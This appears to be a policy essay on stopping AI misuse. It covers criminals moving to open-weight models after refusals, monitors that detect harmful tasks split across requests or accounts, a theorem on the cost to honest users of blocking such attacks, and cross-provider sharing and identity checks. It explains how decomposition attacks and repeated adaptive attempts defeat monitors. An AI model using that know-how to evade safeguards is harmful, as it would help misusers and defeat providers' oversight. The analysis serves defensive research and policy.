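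These procedures are better than what Google DeepMind's clause requires, but they don't solve the problem of the ten releases. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems add relatively little, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic can't avoid those risks, but the industry as a whole can, because they depend on decisions by other companies that may be making the same argument about Anthropic.

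### Where criminals go when a model refuses

The frameworks assume that misusers will switch, and there is some evidence that they do. The security company ReliaQuest (2026) reported on 23 June that criminals' preference had shifted towards open-weight models without refusals, such as versions of Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Users of criminal forums regularly complained about the safeguards on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. One called OpenAI's models unusable, and another said even the smartest model was useless if they couldn't get past its restrictions.

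These criminals accept a weaker model because it is more dependable. According to ReliaQuest, ways around the big companies' safeguards still circulate, but they don't work consistently enough for an attack that has to run without interruption. An open-weight model gives more predictable answers, can run privately on the criminal's own computer, and doesn't depend on a company that might end the session.

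A safeguard that often fails can still hinder a criminal. Suppose an attack has 100 steps, all of which must succeed. If a model completes each step 99.5% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, this falls to 13%. The effect is the same whether the failures come from refusals or from a weaker model's mistakes. A criminal who notices a failure can retry that step, so the real effect is smaller, but unreliable tools still make long attacks less likely to succeed.

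ReliaQuest sells protection against cyberattacks, and its announcement gives no count of the criminals who had switched. Other evidence suggests that many had not. Three weeks later, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that hackers were still more likely to use mainstream models such as Claude. *Dark AI*, by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on criminal forums and similar sites and found that over 77% concerned ways around the restrictions on public models. Interest rose sharply from December 2025 to January 2026, after several companies had released new models.

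Those posts show what people want to discuss, which may not be what they use. Somebody who has moved to a model that never refuses has no reason to ask how to get around refusals. One of the releases that BI.ZONE connects with the rise was DeepSeek-V3.2, which is an open-weight model, so the 77% isn't the share of criminals who stay with closed models. Most likely, many criminals use both closed and open-weight models, like the four hacking groups that CrowdStrike studied, which used Claude alongside DeepSeek's models.

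The alternatives are also less attractive than they sound. The security company Rapid7 describes a criminal market in chatbots, adapted models and stolen accounts. Some services are useful, but others are only public models at inflated prices, and many are frauds or don't last long. A beginner who leaves a mainstream chatbot may pay more for a worse model or get nothing for the money. An experienced criminal can avoid this market by downloading an open-weight model.

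Developers' safety policies differ too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison that predates Anthropic's February change, lists twelve developers that had published such policies. Neither Alibaba, which makes Qwen, nor Mistral is among them. A developer can have safeguards without publishing a policy, but users can remove refusals from an open-weight model either way.

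None of this evidence measures how much misuse a refusal prevents. A better study would follow the same criminals before and after a company tightened its safeguards and record how many gave up, how many switched providers and how well they did afterwards. These are the quantities in the fraud example.

### How long a refusal protects a new ability

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Refusals by other companies therefore protect against a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it too. If a closed model learns to find a certain kind of software flaw in January and an open-weight model can do the same in September, refusals can delay misuse by up to eight months. That may be long enough for software companies to find and fix many of the flaws.

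In a cybersecurity plan from April 2026, OpenAI predicted that the most advanced hacking abilities were unlikely to stay with a few leading American companies for long, but it didn't give a number of months.

A single figure for how far open-weight models lag could mislead, because they may be far behind on one dangerous task and equal on another. In the biology tests by Brown and colleagues, Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5's help but did gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For someone with that open-weight model, only Gemini's refusals, of the two, still mattered on those questions. A useful measurement would compare models on the dangerous task itself, after removing the open-weight model's refusals.

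Open-weight models' lag behind the best models may also matter less than it seems, because many misusers don't use the best models. Apart from one case of illicit copying, the misuse that Anthropic (2026) described in September involved none of its strongest models. If open-weight models are less than a year behind the best, a criminal using a year-old closed model would lose little by switching to an open-weight model. But the criminal may be using the older model only because the newest one refuses, in which case the newest model's safeguards are already forcing the criminal to accept a worse model.

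### When substitution defeats a safeguard

Substitution defeats a safeguard when a person can easily get another model that is able to do the task and won't refuse, and switching is little trouble compared with what they hope to gain. A short phishing email probably meets these conditions. Many models can write one, including small ones that run on a laptop, so a company whose model refuses to write suspicious emails mostly inconveniences its honest users.

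If one of the conditions fails, the safeguard makes misuse harder. The remaining models may be unable to find a new flaw in well-protected software, or may make too many mistakes to carry out a long attack without expert supervision. The person may also lack the skill to run an open-weight model. These obstacles affect a lone beginner much more than a government agency or a professional gang, which can pay for hardware and specialists.

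A criminal who is refused may switch to an open-weight model on a private computer. That model may be worse, but no AI company can then see the requests, close the account or warn the victims. If open-weight models already do a task well, a company may prevent more harm by watching for signs of an attack than by refusing every doubtful request. Refusing is more clearly worthwhile when those models can't yet do the task, because the person who leaves has no equally good alternative.

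## Whether a provider can recognise a harmful task split across requests

To stop a harmful task split across requests, a company has to work out which requests belong together. Monitors that keep a history can do this fairly well if the company knows which requests came from the same person. If it doesn't, a mathematical result from August 2026 quantifies how much stopping the task burdens honest users.

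### Why one request can't settle the matter

A filter that reads one request at a time can't distinguish a fraudster's invoice reminder from an honest firm's if the wording is the same. The parts of harmful tasks often look just as ordinary, but on average they differ slightly from other requests. Brown and colleagues measured how much of that difference a filter can detect. They split questions that strong models refuse, and similar questions that the models answer, then had Llama Guard, a standard filter made by Meta, rate the parts. The filter's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen part of a refused question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen part of an answered one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect filter would score 1.

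Llama Guard scored 0.60, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks, where the harmful aim is still present in the request. Brown and colleagues trained the filter on a fifth of the examples, which raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. This test was favourable because the same AI model had written both the training and test examples. A filter with a score of 0.76 would still make many mistakes.

### Keeping a record of each user

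Stateful monitoring gives the company more evidence. For each user, Brown and colleagues kept a list of up to 30 requests that the trained filter had rated most suspicious, from a history of 10 to 400. A language model then read the list and judged the user. Because the list keeps the most suspicious requests rather than the latest, a busy week of ordinary use doesn't push them off.

With this record, the score of Llama-3-70B, a fairly large model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The trained filter, which is much smaller, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the record seems to help mainly when the model reading it is good at making connections. False alarms rose considerably when only a small share of a user's requests belonged to the harmful task. The method requires that the company can trace every request to one user.

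Monitoring is easier still when the whole task takes place in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this case with AI agents, which can use tools such as email. Their test included 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones. A monitor given only the agent's latest message scored 0.90, and one given the whole conversation scored 0.96.

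These scores are much higher than Llama Guard's 0.60, probably because an agent eventually has to do something harmful, such as emailing stolen passwords to a stranger. A chatbot that only answers questions may never do anything harmful itself, because the user does the harmful part elsewhere.

Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first warning came after the agent had started to do something harmful but before it had finished the task. Even with the monitors designed to judge the agent's actions, this happened in only 33–50% of harmful conversations. Nearly all the other warnings came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early warning can still stop an attack, but an honest user might have produced the same evidence. The monitors were also allowed to flag 10% of harmless conversations, which would be far too many for a service with millions of users.

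### Finding related requests among many users

If the parts of a task arrive in separate chats, the provider first has to find them. Ordinary search software matches similar wording, which doesn't help much when one question is about batteries and another about motors. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small retrieval model to find requests that serve the same hidden aim. The model turns each request into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists more similar when two requests come from the same task. For each new request, the system fetches the earlier requests with the most similar lists, and a second model judges them all together.

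The retrieval model has only 22 million parameters. When Liao and colleagues reworded the requests, the model's ten best matches still included, on average, 65% of the other parts of the same task. For the best general-purpose model they tried, which is more than 25 times larger, the average was 59%.

Llama-3.1-8B, the model that judged the requests, recognised 50% of the harmful cases when it saw one related request and 77% when it saw five. In both cases, about 91% of its warnings, or slightly more, were correct. That share would be much lower in real use, where harmful tasks are far rarer than in a test.

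Liao and colleagues also hid the test requests among 50,000 real ones from chatbot users. The top match still belonged to the right task about 95% of the time. But this rate fell to 77% when, for each test request, they added five requests on similar subjects with different aims. They offer the retrieval model as a way to decide which cases deserve a closer look. They warn that it could block honest users by combining unrelated requests, and that a company would have to store and search sensitive conversations to use it.

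Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks for attacks across accounts while the service is in use (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). A standard monitor rates how suspicious each request is, and the system then groups similar requests from different users. If a group collects several moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they are parts of one attack. This slower step is rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

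To test it, they hid hacking exercises, split across several accounts, among ordinary programming and web-browsing sessions:

| Harmless traffic for each unit of harmful traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

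The new monitor is clearly better, but the results are less impressive than they look. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests, even though the attacker might already have had most of the answers by then or been able to ask again afterwards. Harmful conversations are also surely much rarer than one in a hundred on a real service. If one in 100,000 is harmful, a false-block rate of 1.47% means blocking about 1,470 honest conversations for every harmful one that takes place.

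Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. Brown and colleagues used what they learned to improve the monitor. They also found, unexpectedly, that it helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variations of the same jailbreak on different accounts. They say the monitor does not solve the problem of attacks spread over many accounts.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider has no reliable information about who sent a request. Its system also groups requests by aim, and it protects honest users by giving a near-copy of an earlier request the same verdict as the original. The system caught more than 76% of harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

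Those figures are very good, but they depend on which harmless requests were in the test. TwinGate's harmless requests came from general collections of instructions and chats, while its harmful tasks came from safety tests. A monitor could do well on such data partly by noticing sensitive subjects. A real provider also has customers who ask about sensitive subjects for good reasons, and it is most likely to block these customers by mistake.

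### A limit for accounts that can't be linked

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) distinguishes two kinds of false block that honest customers can face. A company can block a request that has nothing to do with any harmful task, which a better monitor could avoid. The more difficult case is a matched request, in which an honest user asks for exactly the help that forms part of a harmful task.

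If three accounts that the provider can't link ask about batteries, motors and sensors, they might belong to three students or to one person building a robot. Everything the provider can see, including the wording and time of each request, is the same in both cases, so any monitor has to make the same decisions in both. Reading the requests more carefully doesn't help, and neither does checking the chatbot's draft answers, which are based on the same requests.

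The company can still stop the task, because it only has to withhold one necessary part. Sun and colleagues calculated how many honest users this affects. They gave the company every advantage except knowledge of who combines the answers: it has a complete history, unlimited computing power and perfect understanding of what each request provides. If the attacker has one attempt at each part, the best result the company can achieve is:

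attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

Attack success is the chance that the attacker completes a task, taking the task that the company protects least well. The other two quantities are counts of matched requests:

- B is the number of matched requests that the company blocks, on average, during one attack.
- D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. To find D, take the part of each task that has the fewest matched requests, and add up these smallest numbers over all the tasks.

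As an example with one task, suppose the robot is a forbidden project. While the attacker is at work, 20 honest people ask the battery question, 5 ask the motor question and 50 ask the sensor question. Blocking the motor question would turn away the fewest honest people. The company receives six motor requests and can't tell which one is the attacker's, so it must block all six to be certain of stopping the project. Five of those requests are honest, so D is 5.

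If the company tosses a coin and blocks the motor question only on heads, it blocks 2.5 honest requests on average and the attacker succeeds half the time, which matches the formula: 1 − 2.5/5 = 0.5. Blocking three of the six requests at random would also stop the attacker half the time and block 2.5 honest requests on average. Whatever the company does, the attacker's request is as likely to be blocked as any of the others, so the company can't stop the attacker more often without blocking more honest requests.

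The formula quantifies the trade-off between safety and usefulness that Glukhov and colleagues had proved. One of the defences they studied also relies on chance, withholding some answers at random.

### What it costs to protect 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 harmful programming tasks, which attackers could complete by combining 365 different pieces of help. The simplest version has one matched request for each piece, 365 in all. The smallest number for each task is then 1, so D is 91.

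To stop every attack, the company must block 91 of the 365 matched requests:

91 / 365 ≈ 25%

If it is willing to block only 1% of them, B is 3.65:

attack success = 1 − 3.65/91 ≈ 96%

A company that keeps false blocks this low therefore stops only about one attack in 25.

Sun and colleagues also collected 11,393 matched requests for the same pieces of help, with at least ten for each piece. To stop every attack, the company would have to block 1,998 of these requests (D), or 17.5%. If it can block at most 1%, the formula gives an attack success rate of about 94%. The share that must be blocked falls further if several tasks need the same piece, because blocking that piece once protects against them all. When 80% of the pieces were shared, the company had to block 13.4%.

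These percentages refer only to matched requests. If one honest request in a thousand is matched, blocking a quarter of the matched requests would stop one honest request in 4,000. A company might accept that to prevent a harm as serious as a biological attack. But the blocks would fall unevenly on its customers. In the simplest version, nobody could get help with 91 of the 365 pieces, and the people who need those pieces may be the security engineers who protect everyone else.

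### Why it helps to recognise honest users

The formula assumes that honest users and the attacker look equally unfamiliar, but often they don't. An engineering firm may have asked for the same kind of help hundreds of times over years on the same account, whereas someone who has just opened an account to hide a task has no history.

Sun and colleagues considered an extreme case in which all the matched requests for a piece of help come from one stable group of users. The company picks one piece from each task and blocks the first request for it from any group it hasn't seen before. Each honest group has one request blocked before the company recognises it. This blocks 91 of the 11,393 matched requests, or about 0.8%, and stops every attacker who comes from an unfamiliar account and tries once. If every honest user also appears under a new identity, the same protection blocks the full 17.5%.

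Real services are presumably somewhere in between. Sun and colleagues tried hundreds of random ways of grouping the honest users, allowing at most 1% of matched requests to be blocked. Attack success was usually between 36% and 91%, with a median of 80%. The result therefore depends a good deal on how many of a company's honest customers are regulars, which is not reported in the published research.

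### Why repeated attempts remove the advantage

A blocked attacker can ask again, perhaps from another account. To keep out someone who tries twice, the company has to block both attempts. The honest newcomers it blocks will try again too, so it blocks about twice as many matched requests as before. In the extreme case above, full protection now requires a block rate of about 1.6% instead of 0.8%. If the rate is capped at 1%, the company can block both attempts only 63% of the time, and the attacker succeeds the other 37%. If the attacker can try 16 times, full protection requires a block rate of about 11%, and the attacker succeeds 92% of the time under the same cap.

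How bad this is depends partly on what the company counts. If it counts honest users who never get an answer, rather than blocked requests, the formula gives the same result for any number of attempts, because an honest user who is refused 16 times has still lost only one answer. A company that is willing to annoy a few people repeatedly is therefore in a better position than the 92% suggests.

An attacker who makes repeated attempts also learns from each answer or refusal which requests tend to get through. In simulations, an attacker who never adjusted succeeded in a median of 47% of cases, and one who learned only from being answered or refused succeeded in 99%. The provider learns much less, because when it blocks a request, it usually can't find out whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user. It therefore has no reliable way to correct its mistakes.

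### The assumptions that carry the theorem

The most important assumption is that the company can see nothing that distinguishes the attacker's request from the matched ones. That is reasonable for a careful attacker with good accounts, but many real misusers are less careful. The malware developer whom OpenAI caught used only a few accounts and kept returning to the same code. Against such people, keeping a record for each user or searching for related requests can work much better than the formula allows.

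The theorem also assumes that honest users want the same help. If no honest user needs one part of a task, the company can block that part without refusing any of them help they need, and a filter that checks each request separately is enough. Sun and colleagues chose their 91 tasks so that every part had at least ten matched requests. The results therefore describe tasks made entirely of ordinary-looking work, while some of the most dangerous tasks may include a step that hardly anyone has a good reason to ask about.

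The formula's other assumptions matter less. One is that the tasks share no parts, which makes protection look somewhat harder than it may be. Another is that the attacker can't complete a task in any other way, which makes protection look easier. An attack also counts as successful once the attacker has received all the answers, whether or not they work.

Splitting a task often fails even without a defence. Sun and colleagues started the main part of their study with 491 tasks, and the separate answers worked and fit together for only 262 of them (53%). They removed the rest before testing any defence, so the 96% applies only to tasks that people can split successfully.

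The tasks were artificial, and AI models wrote the matched requests. Nobody outside the companies knows how often honest customers ask for the same things as attackers, or how often attackers use accounts that a company can't link. The formula shows how the downsides of protection depend on these two frequencies, but only the companies' records could supply the figures.

### Tests of ten policies

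Sun and colleagues also tested ten monitoring policies, including one with no defence. They adapted several from existing monitors so that all of them used the same information. A policy was acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of matched requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table shows the results when the attacker had one attempt. "Blocked" is the share of matched requests that the policy blocked.

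| Policy | Attack success, tasks like those in training | Blocked | Attack success, new kinds of task | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Filter based on words and letters | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Standard safety filter | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grouping across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a summary of past requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
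| Judge with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge with a neutral list of past requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of every piece | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy either exceeded the 1% cap or left attack success above 97%. The judge with a summary of past requests nearly stopped the attacks on new kinds of task, but only by blocking almost two-thirds of the honest users who wanted the same help. In some easier set-ups, two of the policies stopped most or all first attempts within the caps, but a single further attempt brought attack success back to about 99%.

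The adapted monitors' poor results are weaker evidence than they seem. The four policies that used a language model as a judge, including the one that groups requests across accounts, all used a small model with 2 billion parameters. It was given at most 400 characters of each request, and nearly all the matched requests began with a longer passage of background, so the text it was given often left out what the user was asking for. A stronger model given the full requests might do noticeably better.

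TwinGate had a similar problem, since the adapted version read only about 4% of a typical request. After Sun and colleagues corrected this, it could recognise sensitive requests again, but it still couldn't block any attacks within the caps. This is compatible with its earlier success, because the first test required it to separate harmful tasks from unrelated ones, not to separate people who wanted the same thing, as the second did.

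The same explanation probably applies to the monitor built by Brown and colleagues. Its harmless traffic consisted of ordinary programming and web browsing, so the parts of a hacking task could stand out as a group. If the traffic had included many honest security engineers asking for the same parts, the monitor would have had to block more of them to catch as many attacks.

The last row of the table is the best evidence for the theorem, because misreading requests can't explain the result. The policy in that row had exact information about which piece of help each request would provide, which no real monitor has. Adding up that help across all accounts stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched requests. Keeping a separate total for each account the company could recognise blocked no honest requests, but every attacker who used new accounts succeeded.

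### What a better monitor can't replace

Sun and colleagues compared these results with those of a hypothetical monitor that also has information about who will combine the answers. It blocks a request only when the answer would give one person the last missing piece. This stops every attack without affecting honest users. Both monitors interpret the requests perfectly, so the difference between blocking no honest users and blocking a fifth of the matched requests comes entirely from the information about who is behind them.

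Improving the model that reads requests helps a company only up to a point. A better model will block fewer unrelated requests and catch more of the people who use one account, but it can't replace linking accounts when someone uses several that look unconnected. Verifying customers can bring a company closer to the imaginary monitor, but it makes the service less private and shuts out people who can't or won't identify themselves.

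A provider can also make it harder to open new accounts and make repeated attempts. If each new account requires a payment or a waiting period, fewer attackers will reach 16 attempts and gain the advantage that comes with them. Honest newcomers face the same requirement, but most of them need only one account.

The remaining option is to control how people use the answers. If someone asks an AI agent to test a computer system for weaknesses, the company can run the agent's tools in a closed environment and require proof that the system's owner has agreed. This gives the company information it could not get by reading the requests. The approach works for agents, because their actions pass through the company's own software, but not for a chatbot's written answers, which the user can copy and use elsewhere.

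## Sharing information and checking identity across providers

If someone carefully splits a harmful task across several accounts, a company that can't tell the accounts belong together can't stop the task without also refusing honest users. If the person also splits the task across companies, each company receives only some of the requests. Companies could make up for this partly by telling each other about misuse and partly by checking who their users are.

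### What providers could tell each other

Providers could share four kinds of information, listed here from least to most revealing.

| Shared information | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of threats | A false pretext that often gets past refusals | A method that people also use on other services |
| Technical indicators | The address of a server that criminals control | One group using the same equipment with several providers |
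| Matched identifiers of banned accounts | The phone number behind a banned account | A banned user who moves to another provider |
| Pooled request histories | Everything one person asked several chatbots | Harmless-looking parts of one task, divided among providers |

Suppose again that the robot is a forbidden project, and its builder asks one company about batteries, a second about motors and a third about sensors. A description of the threat might warn all three companies about such projects, but it wouldn't identify this person. Technical indicators would help only if investigators already knew about some of the builder's equipment. Matching banned accounts wouldn't help, because no company bans a customer for asking about batteries. Only the companies' pooled histories would contain all three questions, and the companies would still have to work out that the questions came from one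 person.

The less revealing kinds of sharing are therefore most useful against substitution and repeat offenders. Catching a careful person who splits a task between companies seems to require the most intrusive kind.

As a compromise, a company that already suspects a user could ask the others what they know about that user. If six companies had 100 million users each and suspected one in 100,000, they would ask about 6,000 users in total instead of pooling the records of 600 million accounts. But this only works if at least one company suspects the user, and the robot builder gives none of the three companies a reason to.

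### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main sharing arrangement belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it covers three subjects:

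- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in making biological weapons

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving their monitoring and building profiles of attackers.

By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security weaknesses and improved safety procedures, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve good or bad purposes. It says the sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it hasn't published how many attacks or accounts anyone found as a result.

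Most of this belongs in the first two rows of the table. The Forum's examples include information about "potential threat actors", so a company may be able to name a suspect. But the published categories don't mention lists of banned customers or request histories. The agreement is also limited to the most serious risks of advanced AI, so it probably doesn't cover a fraudster who uses three chatbots to write fake invoices.

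The Forum keeps the agreement narrow so that members receive information they can act on. That makes sense for jailbreaks, because a company can test a reported jailbreak on its own model the same day. It suits split tasks less well, because a request that seems too trivial to report may be the part another company needs to recognize the whole task.

Schnabel and Crane note in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) that SpaceXAI and smaller firms are outside the Forum. Mistral and the Chinese developers of Qwen and DeepSeek are also outside it. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

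### Direct sharing and public reports

Companies also share information outside the Forum. Anthropic says it passed intelligence about the operations in its September 2026 report to the authorities and to "industry partners" where appropriate, but it doesn't name them. The Forum's executive director testified to Congress that many developers also have voluntary channels to the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

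Any company can learn from a public report, whether or not it belongs to the Forum. OpenAI recognised the actor behind A2Z this way. In another case, Anthropic found suspected Russian spies attacking hotel guests with a method that Microsoft had described publicly in July 2026. OpenAI says one group's use of several models is a reason it publishes its own reports.

Public reports are slow, though. Anthropic's September report includes operations the company had stopped as early as December. A banned user can open an account with another company the same day.

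### Cooperation against distillation

In the clearest example of rivals working together, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information through the Forum to detect copying of their models by unauthorised distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter. All three had already published information about attempts on their own services, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee.

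The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) justifies this work on the grounds that the copies lack safeguards. The companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate, because the copies compete with the companies' own models.

Sharing information could be quite effective against distillation. When Zhipu found Claude Fable too well protected, its employees turned to another American company's model. A quick warning from Anthropic could have helped that company look for similar accounts, though neither company has said whether Anthropic sent one. Distillation is easier to notice than most split tasks, because a campaign may send millions of requests through thousands of accounts. Success against it would therefore be weak evidence that companies could detect a task split into three questions across providers.

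### Identity checks

An identity check can help a company link accounts to the same person if it stops one person from verifying many accounts. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves before using its advanced models through its programming interface, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language article *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*. Each identity document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under a rule like that, someone who wanted 3,500 accounts at once, as in Alibaba's campaign, would need about 3,500 documents.

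Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask for a physical, government-issued photo ID and a live selfie when someone uses certain capabilities or during routine checks. When Anthropic changed its privacy policy in summer 2026, a spokesperson said the new provision applied only to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Wallstreetcn reported that some ordinary ChatGPT users saw similar requests in June.

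These checks don't link accounts at different companies. Anthropic promises not to share identity data with anyone except its fraud-prevention partners, unless the law requires it. That protects users, but it also means two companies could check the same passport without learning that they share a customer.

Criminals can also steal access to a verified account. In one case from Anthropic's September report, they stole an organisation's API key, the code that lets its software use a model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Checking the key's owner more thoroughly wouldn't have prevented this.

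### Vetted access to the most capable models

Some companies verify professionals before giving them help that most users can't get. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work that is more permissive with approved users. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

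*Request Daybreak Access* describes a programme that gives vetted businesses and security specialists access to OpenAI's most capable models. Applicants must identify themselves and explain their professional use. OpenAI doesn't expect this to prevent all misuse, so it keeps other safeguards in place. According to Meserole, Anthropic's Project Glasswing also gives trusted security practitioners access to advanced hacking capabilities for defence.

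Vetting helps the honest users whom refusals would otherwise hurt most. Suppose 100 security engineers and one attacker ask a company for the same help. If the company has vetted 90 of the engineers, it can refuse everyone else and turn away 10 honest people instead of 100. The remaining 10 may be students, volunteers or employees of small firms, who find it harder to prove a professional need. An engineer vetted by one company also remains unvetted at the others, unless the companies agree to recognise each other's checks.

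### How banks deal with split transactions

American banks have faced a similar problem for decades. If a customer makes three cash deposits of $4,000 on the same day and the bank knows about all of them, it must treat them as one deposit of $12,000 and report it, because the total is over $10,000. Banks must also report many suspicious transactions below that threshold. Both kinds of report go to FinCEN, where investigators can compare reports from different banks.

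Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act also lets banks that notify FinCEN tell each other directly about customers they suspect of laundering money or financing terrorism. The law protects them from liability if they follow its conditions. Taking part is voluntary, so the one bank with the missing information may not answer.

AI companies could copy this arrangement, which resembles the compromise of asking only about suspects. But banks have advantages that AI companies lack. They must identify their customers, they can add up dollar amounts, and they all report to the same authority. Even so, banks file millions of reports a year about customers who have done nothing wrong.

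Structuring deposits is an offence even if the customer earned the money honestly. This lets prosecutors act without proving that the money came from another crime, but it has harmed innocent people. The US tax authority seized money from small businesses because their deposits looked structured, until Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

A similar offence would be easier to write for training compute than for chatbots, because a developer who splits a training run to avoid reporting it is trying to stay below a specific threshold. Chatbot questions have no such threshold, so a prosecutor would have to prove what the person meant to do with the answers. If the prosecutor could prove that, the person may already have committed another crime, such as attempted fraud.

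### What gene-synthesis companies can't see

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order for laboratories. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary industry group, agree to compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms, check their customers and keep records. In 2024 the US government issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. The framework didn't cover privately funded purchases, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

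In some ways, these companies have an easier job than chatbot providers. They can compare an order with known dangerous sequences, whereas nobody has a list of all the harmless questions that could contribute to a harmful project. They also need a delivery address. But each company normally sees only its own orders, so it may not recognise that an order is part of a larger set split among several suppliers. Comparing orders centrally could help, but customers often want to keep their research secret from competitors.

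The gene-synthesis industry's difficulty suggests that identity checks and good filters at each AI company wouldn't be enough either. Someone would also have to combine the suspicious parts from different companies, as FinCEN can with reports from banks.

### Matching customers without revealing the rest

The most obvious objection to sharing is privacy. People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems, and a pool of several companies' conversations would reveal far more than any one company can see. One break-in or government order could expose all of it. Companies can reduce this danger by keeping their own records and exchanging only answers to specific questions.

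Seferis and Fist suggested that cloud companies exchange customer identifiers instead of legal names, and AI companies could do the same for banned accounts. They could scramble each phone number with a standard formula and compare the results, but this would not keep the numbers secret. There are at most 10^10 ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that scrambles a billion a second could try them all in 10 seconds and discover which ones were on a shared list.

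Private set intersection, which Heim and Egan proposed for comparing cloud companies' customer lists, avoids this by using secret keys from both companies, so neither can test guesses on its own. A dishonest company could still fill its own list with guesses, so the companies would need to limit the size of the lists or check where the entries came from.

Privacy-preserving matching is a good answer to the objection for banned accounts, because their identifiers match exactly. It is a much weaker answer for request histories, because exact matching can't connect questions about batteries and motors, which a monitor has to interpret first. Cryptographers have ways to analyse encrypted text, but these are far slower than ordinary software.

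### Wrongly shared bans and people without documents

Every system of bans makes mistakes, and when providers share bans, a user wrongly banned by one can lose access to others. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts. In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans.

Neither percentage is the true error rate. Many of the banned accounts may belong to spammers who never appeal, but some innocent people don't appeal either. If 1% of the roughly 11 million bans without an appeal were mistakes, that would add 110,000 to the 42,000.

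If Anthropic had shared every ban with the Forum's five other members and they had all copied it, the 42,000 mistakes could have led to 210,000 further wrongful bans. Many mistakes can also happen at once. A reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, refers to a "mass suspension event" on 5 July 2026 that OpenAI later reported as resolved. If other companies had automatically copied those suspensions, people could have lost several services on the same day.

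Companies could prevent much of this by treating another company's ban as a reason to look at an account, and banning the user only if they find their own evidence. They could also wait to share a ban until the user has had time to appeal, and pass on every correction. Waiting would give real misusers more time, so a shorter delay would make sense for the most serious threats.

Identity checks also exclude some people. Anthropic doesn't accept digital driving licences, temporary paper documents or student cards, and a user may need a phone with a camera. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that several Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic had suspended their accounts after they verified their identity. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason.

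The usual reply is to ask for identity documents only when someone wants a capability that could do serious harm, so most people would never face a check. This limit is reasonable, but someone who needs only harmless-looking answers could still get them from ordinary chatbots without being checked.

### Competition law

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids rivals to fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts. Warning a competitor about a jailbreak is clearly none of these. But if six of the largest AI companies agreed to refuse the same customers, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott, particularly if one of those customers was a competitor.

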